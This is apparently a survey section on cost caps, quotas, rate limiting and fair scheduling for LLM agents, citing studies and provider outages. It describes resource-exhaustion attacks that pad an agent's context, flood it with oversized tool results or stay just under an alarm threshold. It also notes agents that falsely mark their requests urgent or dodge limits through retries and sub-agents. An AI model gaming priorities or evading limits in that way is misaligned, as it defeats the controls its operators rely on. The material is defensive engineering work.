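Their growth alarm stops a run if the input grows by more than 10,000 tokens from one call to the next. It also reacts to a smaller jump of over 2,000 tokens if that jump is more than three times the size of the first call. The alarm went off in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, so the researchers tested a run that added 9,999 tokens at a time. A separate limit on the size of each call stopped that run on the third turn, after it had cost about ten cents.

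### Releasing money as the task advances

Zhang and colleagues also tested a budget that grows with progress. Each of 24 tasks had ten milestones that the host could verify, so reports of progress from the model or a tool didn't count. Each run started with a limit of $0.10, which the host raised to $0.13 after seven milestones and to $0.16 after all ten.

Under the progress rule, the agent completed 22 of the 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed cap of 10 cents. The fixed cap cut off nine tasks early, while the progress rule cut off none. The average cost rose from 9.9 cents under the fixed cap to 11.3 cents under the progress rule.

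Part of this advantage comes from a larger budget. Runs with a fixed cap of $0.16 might have completed just as many tasks, but the researchers didn't test one. Tying the extra money to progress does mean that a looping or attacked run still stops at about $0.10.

The order of the runs also mattered, because those that went second could benefit from cached text. Runs under the fixed cap completed 4 of 12 tasks when they went first and 9 when they went second. Runs under the progress rule completed 11 in either position. With a warm cache, the rules therefore differed by only two tasks.

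### Step budgets with a recovery reserve

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system for tasks that an operator can divide into steps in advance, such as changing an airline booking. The host gives the next step a token budget only after confirming in the airline's own records that the current step is complete. Each step gets one budget, so an agent can retry or restart a step but gets no new tokens for doing so.

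The host bases these budgets on harmless practice runs. A step needs a larger budget than it will use, because the host has to reserve the most tokens its last call could use. Suppose a step makes three calls that each use 2,000 tokens, and the host reserves 5,000 for each. Before the third call, the step has used 4,000 tokens and needs another 5,000 reserved, so it needs a budget of 9,000 tokens to use 6,000.

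At the start of the run, the host also sets aside part of the total as a recovery reserve. If a step runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host can use the reserve to retry it in a fresh context that contains only verified information, which leaves out any oversized tool result that caused the problem. All the steps share the same reserve and the same limit on attempts, and nothing refills it, so an attacker can't get more tokens by making steps fail.

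Chen and colleagues used simulated customer-service tasks to compare the system with an agent that had the same list of steps but no budgets or recovery. On ordinary tasks, both agents succeeded 76% of the time with a Qwen model. With a DeepSeek model, the system succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 83% for the other agent. Token use differed by less than 2%.

The new system's token savings depended on the type of attack. With the largest oversized tool result, the comparison agent, using Qwen, used 912,800 tokens per task, and the new system used 76.9% fewer. Against repeated error messages, the system saved only 5.1%, because these messages added few tokens. When the attacker kept adding text to the context, it saved 22.5% in the harshest test, but success fell to 43%, compared with 57% for the agent without budgets.

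Switching off the recovery reserve shows how much damage the limits do on their own:

| Attack, all strengths combined | Tasks completed without the reserve | Tasks completed with the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Text that stays in the context | 21% | 58% |
| Oversized tool results | 23% | 64% |
| Repeated errors | 31% | 55% |

The agents used less than 40% of the reserve on average, so the second chance added fairly little to their total use. But the method depends on knowing the steps beforehand and checking each one in a trusted record. That is realistic for bookings and refunds but much harder for a research question or an unfamiliar software bug, where most of the work is finding out what the steps are.

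### Compressing the history

Another way to avoid cutting off useful work is to make the work cheap enough to fit within the cap. Deleting old tool results saves money, but as described earlier, the agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that needed those results. Zhang and colleagues also tried compressing the history. The host replaced each old result with a short summary of its facts, using fixed rules instead of another model call.

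With compression, the agents completed 10 of the 12 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. On these tasks, compression cost about a quarter less than keeping the full text. It also removes most of the padding an attacker might add, since the padding isn't among the facts the rules keep.

The tasks suited this method because each step produced one distinct record that the agent would need later. In a software project, it is often unclear which line of a long log will matter. Compression also doesn't limit how many calls the agent makes, so it can't replace a cap.

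A larger budget doesn't always fix a poor result. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts. In 48 of 60 runs, the result was clearly worse than when the underlying model did the task directly. The researchers then let the runs that had exhausted their budgets continue. Some agents improved substantially, but 47 of the 60 results were still worse.

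### Telling the agent what is left

An agent that is told it has two tool calls left can write up its findings instead of opening another file. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that web search agents made better use of a larger budget of tool calls when a small add-on kept showing them how much was left. Giving them more calls alone didn't improve their results.

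An agent has to know its balance and also judge how much the rest of the task will cost. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this second ability in five models, using box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a warehouse simulation. They recorded runs without a limit, then replayed them. At each turn, they asked the model for either a range that would contain the remaining cost or a statement that the task was impossible.

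Every model underestimated costs more often than it overestimated them, on all four kinds of task. For successful runs on software bugs, GPT-5.2 Instant gave the best estimates, but its estimated range contained the true cost only 44% of the time. Being good at a task is only weakly related to being able to estimate its cost. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, completed the most bug fixes, but its range contained the true cost 30% of the time.

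The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly switched to predicting failure only in the final fifth. Stopping a run when the model labelled the task impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That is worthwhile for a routine job, but perhaps not for an important one.

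These figures come from replays, so the models weren't working under a real limit when they gave their estimates. The savings also don't account for the resources used to request an estimate at every turn, which can be substantial in a long run.

Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to judge whether a task was still possible, which raised its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. But the model's estimated cost ranges still contained the true value at most 47% of the time.

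*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) presents a method for training agents to stay within whatever budget they are given. After each step, the agent is told how many tokens it has left and must state how many its next step will use. In the token version of the test, the budget covers only what the agent writes, so an agent could stay within it and still run up a large bill by reading long files.

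Stating a budget in an agent's prompt doesn't enforce it. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight token limits set in the prompt. The host still needs a cap that works even if the model doesn't follow the prompt.

### Limits on the whole account

Tool servers are unlikely to supply that cap. Zhang and colleagues scanned the code of 3,830 public projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. They looked for limits on tokens, request rates, steps and spending. Only 71 projects had any of these limits, and none had all four.

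This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because a tool server receives only the requests sent to it and can't track what the agent has spent elsewhere. The researchers argue that these limits belong in the host, and their scan didn't cover hosts. The scan does show that an owner who connects an outside tool shouldn't expect it to come with a limit.

A cap in the host can also miss spending that bypasses the host, such as by a forgotten script that uses the same account key or a thief who has copied it. Limits at the model provider or cloud company cover everything that uses the account. According to Khan, OpenAI offers spending limits for an organisation, Anthropic offers them for each workspace, and Amazon's cloud can automatically cut off its model service when spending passes a threshold.

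The owner's programs can't bypass this kind of limit. But the limit can't give each agent in a session its own share, and it covers only one company's charges, so an owner with a $500 limit at each of three providers can still spend $1,500.

Many owners have only an alert, which sends a message but leaves the agent running. How much an alert helps depends on how soon somebody reads the message. Ye and Tan cite a November 2025 news article about a research system with four agents. For eleven days, two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification, and the team found out from an invoice for $47,000. The system had no budget, no stopping rule and no live cost monitoring. The account is second-hand, but it resembles the endless conversations between agents described earlier.

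Assuming a steady rate, that loop cost about $178 an hour. An alert at $1,000 would have gone out within six hours. If it had arrived on a Friday evening and nobody had read it for 60 hours, the loop would have cost another $10,700. A hard cap of $1,000 would have stopped the loop without anyone having to respond.

Even a hard cap can act late if it relies on delayed billing data. With a delay of 12 hours, a $1,000 cap would have stopped the same loop at about $3,100. The faster a run spends, the more expensive the delay becomes. The thousand sub-agents in the earlier example cost about $1,550 in input even with caching, and if they all finish within an hour, all of that money is spent before the first billing figures arrive. Only a limit in the host can stop a run like that in time.

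An account cap also stops agents that are doing useful work, so owners can set a tight cap for each run and a looser one for the account. If a company starts 100 runs a day and caps each at $1, the runs can't spend much more than $100 in total. An account cap of $150 a day would then take effect only if something was spending money outside the host's control.

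## Quotas and scheduling on shared systems

A budget limits how much an agent may use in total, but not when the agent uses it or how many other agents are running at the time. Suppose a company starts 1,000 agents at once, each with a $1 cap, and each agent queries the company's database once every five seconds. The database receives 200 queries a second. If it can answer only 100 a second, the queue keeps growing even though no agent is near its cap.

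The operator can prevent this by limiting how fast queries arrive and by deciding whose work goes first when there is too much of it.

### Token buckets

Many services limit the rate of requests with a token bucket. The tokens in its name are permits to send a request and have nothing to do with the text tokens that models process. It works like this:

1. The operator gives a client a bucket that holds up to 100 permits and starts full.
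2. The system adds 10 permits a second and discards any that don't fit.
3. Each request uses up one permit.
4. When the bucket is empty, the system refuses further requests or makes them wait for new permits.

The client can send 100 requests at once, and after that only 10 a second. In the first minute it can send at most 100 + 60 × 10 = 700 requests. The size of the bucket limits bursts, and the refill rate limits sustained use. An agent that opens 80 files at the start of a task doesn't have to wait, but one that has been idle for a week still has only 100 permits.

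A simpler limit might, for example, allow 60 requests a minute and restart the count every minute. A client could then send 120 requests in two seconds, 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next.

Separate buckets don't protect the service if there are too many of them. A thousand agents, each with a full bucket, can send 100,000 requests at once and 10,000 a second from then on, so the operator also needs a limit on all agents' requests combined.

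### Charging for work done

A bucket that deducts one permit per request, like other limits that count requests, ignores how much processing each request needs. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two clients that send the same number of requests, one with 2,000 text tokens per request and the other with 200. The first client gets ten times as much processing.

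The operator can instead deduct permits in proportion to the work. A model call could use one permit per input token and more than one per output token. The system can reserve enough permits for the longest possible answer, just as a host reserves money under a spending cap.

For a database query, it may be easier to deduct the processor time after the query finishes and let the client's balance fall below zero. Suppose a client earns a tenth of a second of processor time every second. If its balance is zero and it runs a query that takes 60 seconds of processor time, it has to wait ten minutes before it can run another.

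Even a well-chosen limit can waste capacity, because it restricts a client even when nobody else is using the machine. A higher limit wastes less but gives less protection at busy times.

### The Virtual Token Counter

Sheng and colleagues avoid fixed limits with a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter. It keeps a running count of the service each client has received, and whenever there is room for another request, it takes one from the client with the lowest count. In their tests, an input token added one to the count and an output token added two.

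Suppose Ana's agent sends requests of 2,000 tokens and Ben's sends requests of 200. Both always have requests waiting, the machine handles one at a time, and every token counts the same. Ana's first request raises her token count to 2,000. The scheduler then serves ten of Ben's requests, which brings his count to 2,000 as well, before it serves Ana again. Each gets half of the processing, however many requests they send.

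If Ben has nothing to run for an hour, Ana gets the whole machine. When he comes back, the scheduler raises his count to the level of the clients that are still waiting. Otherwise, Ben could claim the whole hour he missed and shut Ana out. Sheng and colleagues tested a scheduler without this step, and a client that had been idle for part of the first five minutes got far more than its share in the next five.

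In another test, two clients sent 90 and 180 requests a minute, each more than half of the machine's capacity. Both received the same amount of service, whereas under first come, first served, the client that sent more requests received more.

The scheduler also provably keeps the difference in service between two clients within a fixed limit, no matter how long they compete, as long as both always have requests waiting. With the settings of the main tests, the limit is 40,000 weighted tokens, twice the weighted token count of a full batch of output. No scheduler that keeps the machine busy and never interrupts a running request can guarantee a limit below half of that.

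To compare the method with rate limits, the researchers replayed ten minutes of traffic from a public chatbot site, treating 27 models on the site as 27 clients of one machine:

| Method | Tokens processed per second | Average gap in service (lower is more equal) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 777 | 434 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 340 | 84 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 747 | 309 |
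| Virtual Token Counter | 779 | 252 |

The strict rate limit divided service most equally, but it left more than half of the machine's capacity unused. The looser limit recovered most of that capacity but lost most of the protection. The Virtual Token Counter is the better choice for an operator with expensive chips, although it doesn't make service perfectly equal over short periods.

### Scheduling whole tasks

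A scheduler that treats each request fairly can still serve an agent poorly, because an agent's calls depend on one another and the delays add up. If fifty sequential calls each wait two seconds, the task takes 100 seconds longer. Token counts also measure load imperfectly. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single count can be fair to everyone, and uses separate counters for fairness to users and for resource use.

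*Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) schedules whole agent tasks. It calculates the order in which the tasks would finish if they shared the machine equally, then serves them in that order, letting each use as much of the machine as it can. If two tasks each need the whole machine for 100 seconds and share it equally, both finish after 200 seconds. Running them one after the other lets one finish after 100 seconds without delaying the other. With two real document-merging tasks, this reduced the average completion time from 210 to 166 seconds.

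To find the order, the scheduler has to estimate how much memory each task will occupy and for how long. For a call with *p* input tokens and *d* output tokens, the cost is:

Memory cost = p·d + d²/2

A call with 1,000 input tokens and a 200-token answer counts as 220,000 units of usage. With a 2,000-token answer, it counts as 4 million, about 18 times as much for ten times the output, because a longer answer takes more time to write and occupies more memory as it grows.

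In a test with 300 agent tasks, Justitia reduced the average completion time by 57.5% compared with the Virtual Token Counter. It finished 92% of the tasks no later than the Virtual Token Counter did, and delayed the others by at most 26%. Its predictions of the tasks' resource use were off by 53% on average, but such errors had little effect on speed. When the researchers multiplied or divided the true values by random factors of up to three, the average completion time rose by only 9.5%.

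The tasks in this test came from nine known types, such as summarising a long file in parts, and the scheduler learned to predict each type from 100 examples. A coding agent that may finish in ten calls or get stuck for 300 is much harder to predict.

*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Duru, a system that schedules agents without predictions. Duru tracks how long each agent's model calls have taken so far and estimates how long they would have taken on an otherwise idle machine. It scores each agent by comparing this slowdown with the slowdown an equal share would have produced. An agent with a score of 1 has received its fair share, and one with a higher score has fallen behind. Agents with the highest scores go first. If a waiting agent reaches a score of 1 and there is no room in memory, Duru admits it anyway and pauses others.

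The admission rule addresses a side effect of caching. While an agent runs a tool, the service can keep its processed context in the chip's memory, which saves work when the agent returns but takes up space that waiting agents need. In one test by Lee and colleagues, keeping the context in memory improved the typical agent's score from 1.4 to 1.0, but the score that only one agent in a hundred exceeded worsened from 6.6 to 10.7.

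Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru's one-in-a-hundred score was on average 44.4% lower than that of a version of Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models. Duru's throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of Dynamo's. In one combination Duru's score was worse, because agents had to compete with other agents' long inputs, and changing the order of work doesn't fix that.

They also simulated 48 hours of traffic from GitHub's Copilot. Duru kept 97.4% of agent tasks within five times their standalone processing time, compared with 93.4% for Dynamo, and needed an average of 76 graphics processors instead of 89. Fairer scheduling can therefore also be cheaper, at least in simulation, because an operator that adds machines whenever some agents fall far behind has to add them less often.

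### Limits on the machine

Agents also compete for the computer that runs their tools. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends putting each agent, or each class of agents, in its own Linux control group with limits on processor time, memory, and disk reads and writes. An operator can add limits on disk space, the number of processes and running time. Some of these limits slow the agent down, while others make its commands fail:

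| Limit | What happens when the agent reaches it | Possible effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Commands get less time on the processor | Slow tests exceed their own time limits |
| Memory, soft limit | The operating system slows the program and tries to free memory | Commands take longer |
| Memory, hard limit | The operating system kills a program | A test run fails, or the agent program dies and loses its context |
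| Disk reads and writes | Commands wait for the disk | Installations take longer |
| Disk space | Programs can't save data | Installations fail and logs stop |
| Number of processes | New programs can't start | Commands fail for reasons unrelated to the code |
| Running time | The host ends the command or the whole run | A half-finished change may remain |

An agent can easily misread these failures. If a test times out because the processor is busy, the agent may try to fix code that was already correct. The host can prevent this by adding a line identifying the limit to the command's output.

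Hard memory limits are particularly risky for agents because agents run the same tests repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues found at least three consecutive runs of the same test command in 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with another, and the longest series had 56 runs. Rerunning tests after a correction is normal, but some of the memory stayed in use after each run, up to 502 megabytes, so a limit that is high enough for the first run may cause a later run to be killed.

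Killing and restarting an agent is also slow. Starting the container and the agent program took 31% to 48% of the total task time in these tests, and a restarted agent may take a completely different approach. Zheng and colleagues therefore prefer to slow down or freeze low-priority programs. They replayed the memory use of three recorded agent runs, which together needed about 1,233 megabytes, on a machine with 1,100 megabytes. The operating system killed one of the three runs without their controller, but all three finished with it, and the high-priority run took only 2.8% longer.

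*TideSand* (2026) describes a later version of this controller. When memory runs short, the controller limits each low-priority agent to its current use plus 256 megabytes and freezes any agent that stays over its limit for three seconds. Freezing preserves an agent's work, but the agent still holds most of its memory, so freezing helps only if the shortage is brief.

### Backoff, circuit breakers and load shedding

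Quotas don't prevent every overload, because capacity can also fall. Clients and servers then need ways to reduce the load quickly.

With exponential backoff, a client doubles its waiting time after each failed attempt, for example from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and 16. This isn't enough if many clients fail at the same moment, because they all retry together. Each client should therefore wait a random time between zero and the doubled value. Suppose 1,000 agents lose their connection at once to a server that can handle 100 requests a second. With a fixed wait, all 1,000 retry at the same time. If they spread their retries randomly over 16 seconds, the server receives about 63 a second and has capacity left for other requests.

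A client can also limit retries to a share of its normal traffic. If retries may add at most 10%, 80 requests a second become 88 attempts during a failure, instead of the 320 in the earlier example with three retries per request.

A circuit breaker stops all requests to a failing service. It might open when half of the last 100 requests have failed, reject everything for 30 seconds, and then let a few requests through as a test. If they succeed, traffic resumes. An open breaker also saves an agent from waiting for a reply that won't come. A breaker that opens too easily can cause an outage by cutting clients off from a service that still works for most of them.

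Backoff depends on the clients' cooperation, but a server can shed load by itself. If 120 requests a second arrive at a server that can handle 100, it can refuse 25 of them. The other 95 then take an average of 0.2 seconds each, by the queueing formula given earlier. Refusing a request has to take little computation, so the server should do it before checking a login or querying a database.

Which requests a service refuses matters more for agents than for ordinary visitors. If a service refuses the 49th call of a 50-call run and the agent gives up, the work of the first 48 calls is wasted. Refusing to start new runs wastes less work.

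### GitHub's repair list

The August 2026 outages at GitHub show how these controls can be absent or badly set even at a large company. In GitHub's availability report for that month, Oleksy lists the weaknesses and the planned repairs:

| Control | What was wrong | Planned repair |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | A bug made clients flood a login service | Fix the clients and review retry and backoff limits |
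| Circuit breaker | Actions, the service that runs automatic tests, had no automatic one | Add one that slows incoming work when the database shows strain |
| Automatic scaling | It ignored the limits of helper programs that carry network traffic | Include those limits in the scaling rules |
| Load shedding | Backlogs took too long to clear | Improve how the system sheds load and works through a backlog |
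| Spare capacity | A routine update was enough to overload Actions | Add capacity and avoid reducing it during updates |

The hand-set limits were too high to protect the database on 26 August, but on 6 August internal rate limits slowed the recovery until engineers raised them. A fixed limit is unlikely to suit both a failing system and one that is catching up, which is a good reason to use controls that respond to measured load.

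Some controls did work, including new load-shedding tools that engineers used at the edge of GitHub's network during the August incidents. Oleksy also reports that overload protection for Git, the system that stores the code, let it serve 6.4% more traffic while reducing the longest delay by 78%, but Oleksy doesn't explain how GitHub measured this.

### Weekly and peak-hour limits

Model providers also limit usage on subscriptions, where heavy users pay no more than light ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally limited usage only within each five-hour window. The company added a weekly limit on 28 August 2025.

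Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, said it was introducing the limit because some customers ran Claude around the clock in the background, which affected capacity for everyone, and others shared accounts or resold access. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature* (2025), one customer on a $200 plan consumed "tens of thousands in model usage", at least about a hundred times the monthly fee. Anthropic expected the new limit to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

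Customers on the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, the cheaper of two models, and 24 to 40 hours with Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a customer could reach the Sonnet limit only by running agents in parallel. Users objected that Anthropic was punishing many people for the behaviour of a few, and that long projects would hit the limit sooner.

The two limits resemble the two settings of a token bucket. The five-hour window restricts short bursts, and the weekly limit restricts sustained use (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*). Neither prevents many customers from working at the same time, so in March 2026 Anthropic introduced a limit that depends on the time of day. On weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, customers use up their five-hour allowance faster, but the weekly limit stays the same.

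An Anthropic engineer announced tighter peak-hour session limits for Claude on X, and TechRadar's *Claude serre la vis sur son utilisation aux heures de pointe* (2026) criticises the company for not using an official channel. The engineer estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, and advised them to move background jobs to quieter hours. That works for an overnight test run but doesn't help someone working with an agent during office hours. Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude's Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* reports complaints about missed deadlines and stalled projects.

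Users also find the limits hard to understand. In January 2026, some Claude Code users complained, citing their own logs, that their allowance had shrunk. Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits* reports that Anthropic replied that a temporary holiday bonus had ended. The users couldn't easily check this because their usage statistics were incomplete.

Anthropic later relaxed both limits. It permanently doubled the five-hour limit on 6 May, according to Vonk, and Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) announced a temporary 50% increase in the weekly limit from 13 May. When Anthropic extended this increase to the end of August, it said that it hoped to make the increase permanent but that capacity might be tight. Vonk describes scheduling heavy work for just after the weekly reset, which could create a new peak in demand if many customers'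 limits reset at the same time.

### From flat fees to metered billing

In April 2026, GitHub paused new sign-ups for individual Copilot plans and tightened usage limits, because long agent sessions running in parallel regularly used far more resources than the plans allowed for. Later that month it announced metered billing from 1 June. GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and a session of several hours could cost a customer the same, and that the company had been absorbing much of the extra cost of running the longer sessions.

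Every plan now includes credits worth one cent each, and Copilot deducts them according to the tokens a customer uses and the price of the chosen model. GitHub also removed a fallback that had let customers continue with a cheaper model once their allowance ran out. Companies can pool their employees' credits and set budgets for the whole organisation, a department or a single user.

Prices vary widely between models. Jacobs, in *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*, gives $1.25 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 nano and about $30 for GPT-5.5. Copilot's $10 plan included 1,500 credits, or $15 worth of use, and its $39 plan included 7,000 credits.

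Many developers were angry. SoylentNews (2026), reposting an article from The Register, quotes one who paid more than $6 for a single request, which would be 40% of the monthly credits in the $10 plan. Another said the change replaced a "predictable subscription" with a "stressful meter-based" service. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* adds that it is extremely hard to estimate how many tokens a query about a large project will use.

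These reports come from people with a reason to complain, so they are weak evidence of the typical bill. Jacobs also mentions a developer who used 161 credits on a productive day by asking for small, specific changes. At that rate, the $39 plan would last 43 days. The objection that bills are unpredictable is stronger, since costs vary so much between runs of the same task. The switch from a flat fee to metered billing moved the risk of an expensive run from GitHub to the customer.

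Metering gives customers a reason to use less, but it doesn't create capacity or spread demand over the day. A customer willing to pay can still start a thousand agents at the busiest hour. GitHub had also paused self-serve purchases of its Business plan in April. It didn't announce the reopening of Business and Enterprise sign-ups until 28 August (GitHub, 2026), almost three months after the new billing began.

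### One user with many identities

A per-user quota works only if the system can tell users apart. Suppose ten customers share a machine equally, so each gets 10%. If one of them opens nine more accounts, that customer holds 10 of 19 shares, or 53%, and each of the other nine gets about 5%.

Sub-agents can have the same effect if the scheduler counts each one as a separate user. Duru prevents this by giving each task one share, which the main agent and its sub-agents divide. A user can still get ten shares by starting ten tasks, so the operator also needs a limit for each paying customer.

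Providers can make extra accounts harder to open by requiring a payment card or a verified organisation. Metered billing also removes much of the incentive to open them, because ten accounts cost as much to use as one account with ten times the traffic. Free services have neither protection. Quotas can also group users too broadly. If a university counts as one customer, a single student's runaway agent can use up everyone's share.

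### Using up someone else's quota

An attacker with a copy of an account's key can deny service to the account's owner by using up most of the quota. Suppose the account is limited to 10 requests a second, and the owner's agents normally use all 10. If the attacker sends another 90 a second and the system serves requests in the order they arrive, the owner's agents get only about one request a second.

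When an account's key is stolen, fair scheduling between accounts protects other customers but not the account's owner. The owner can limit the damage by giving each agent its own key and its own part of the quota, so that a stolen key affects only one agent. The operator should also verify a client's identity before counting a request against its quota. If a website tracks quotas by the name a bot gives, anyone can use up a company's quota by sending requests under that company's name.

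### Urgent work

A quota that limits total use without regard to priority can block the most important task. A company's agents might use up the weekly allowance on documentation by Thursday, leaving none to investigate an outage soon afterward. At Wikidata, the limits for heavy users also blocked the program that kept the data up to date.

The simplest protection is to reserve part of the quota for emergencies, though that part will sit unused most of the time. A scheduler can also give some clients more weight. In a version of the Virtual Token Counter, a client with twice another's weight gets twice the service when both have requests waiting. Lee and colleagues found that cloud providers sell similar options, including reserved capacity, priority service and cheaper processing that may be delayed.

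Priority scheduling doesn't work if every request is marked urgent. If agents can mark their own requests as urgent for free, an agent trained to finish its task quickly has an incentive to do so. Charging more for urgent requests, or giving them a small separate quota, makes the label more reliable.

### Agents that retry after a refusal

When a system refuses a request, the model can retry it on top of the network library's own retries. It can also switch to another tool or hand the job to a sub-agent, which may reset the retry count. As a result, a limit meant to reduce load may increase it.

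Retrying also costs the owner money, because each refusal triggers another call to the model. If an agent with a cached context of 100,000 tokens retried every ten seconds for eight hours and was refused every time, it would cost its owner about $58 at Claude Fable 5.2's price, excluding output and any growth of the context.

The host can avoid most of this by handling the wait itself. If the service's reply includes the time until the next permit, the host can pause the tool call and return to the model only when it has a result or the wait is too long for the task. It should apply the same wait to all sub-agents that use the service, because otherwise each one will hit the limit separately.

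When waiting won't help, the system needs to tell the model why. After the operating system kills a command for using too much memory, the controller by Zheng and colleagues adds a message that reports the peak memory use and suggests trying something smaller. An agent could then run one test file instead of the whole suite. The researchers tested their memory controls only on recordings of earlier runs, so it is unknown how often agents would follow the advice instead of rerunning the same command.
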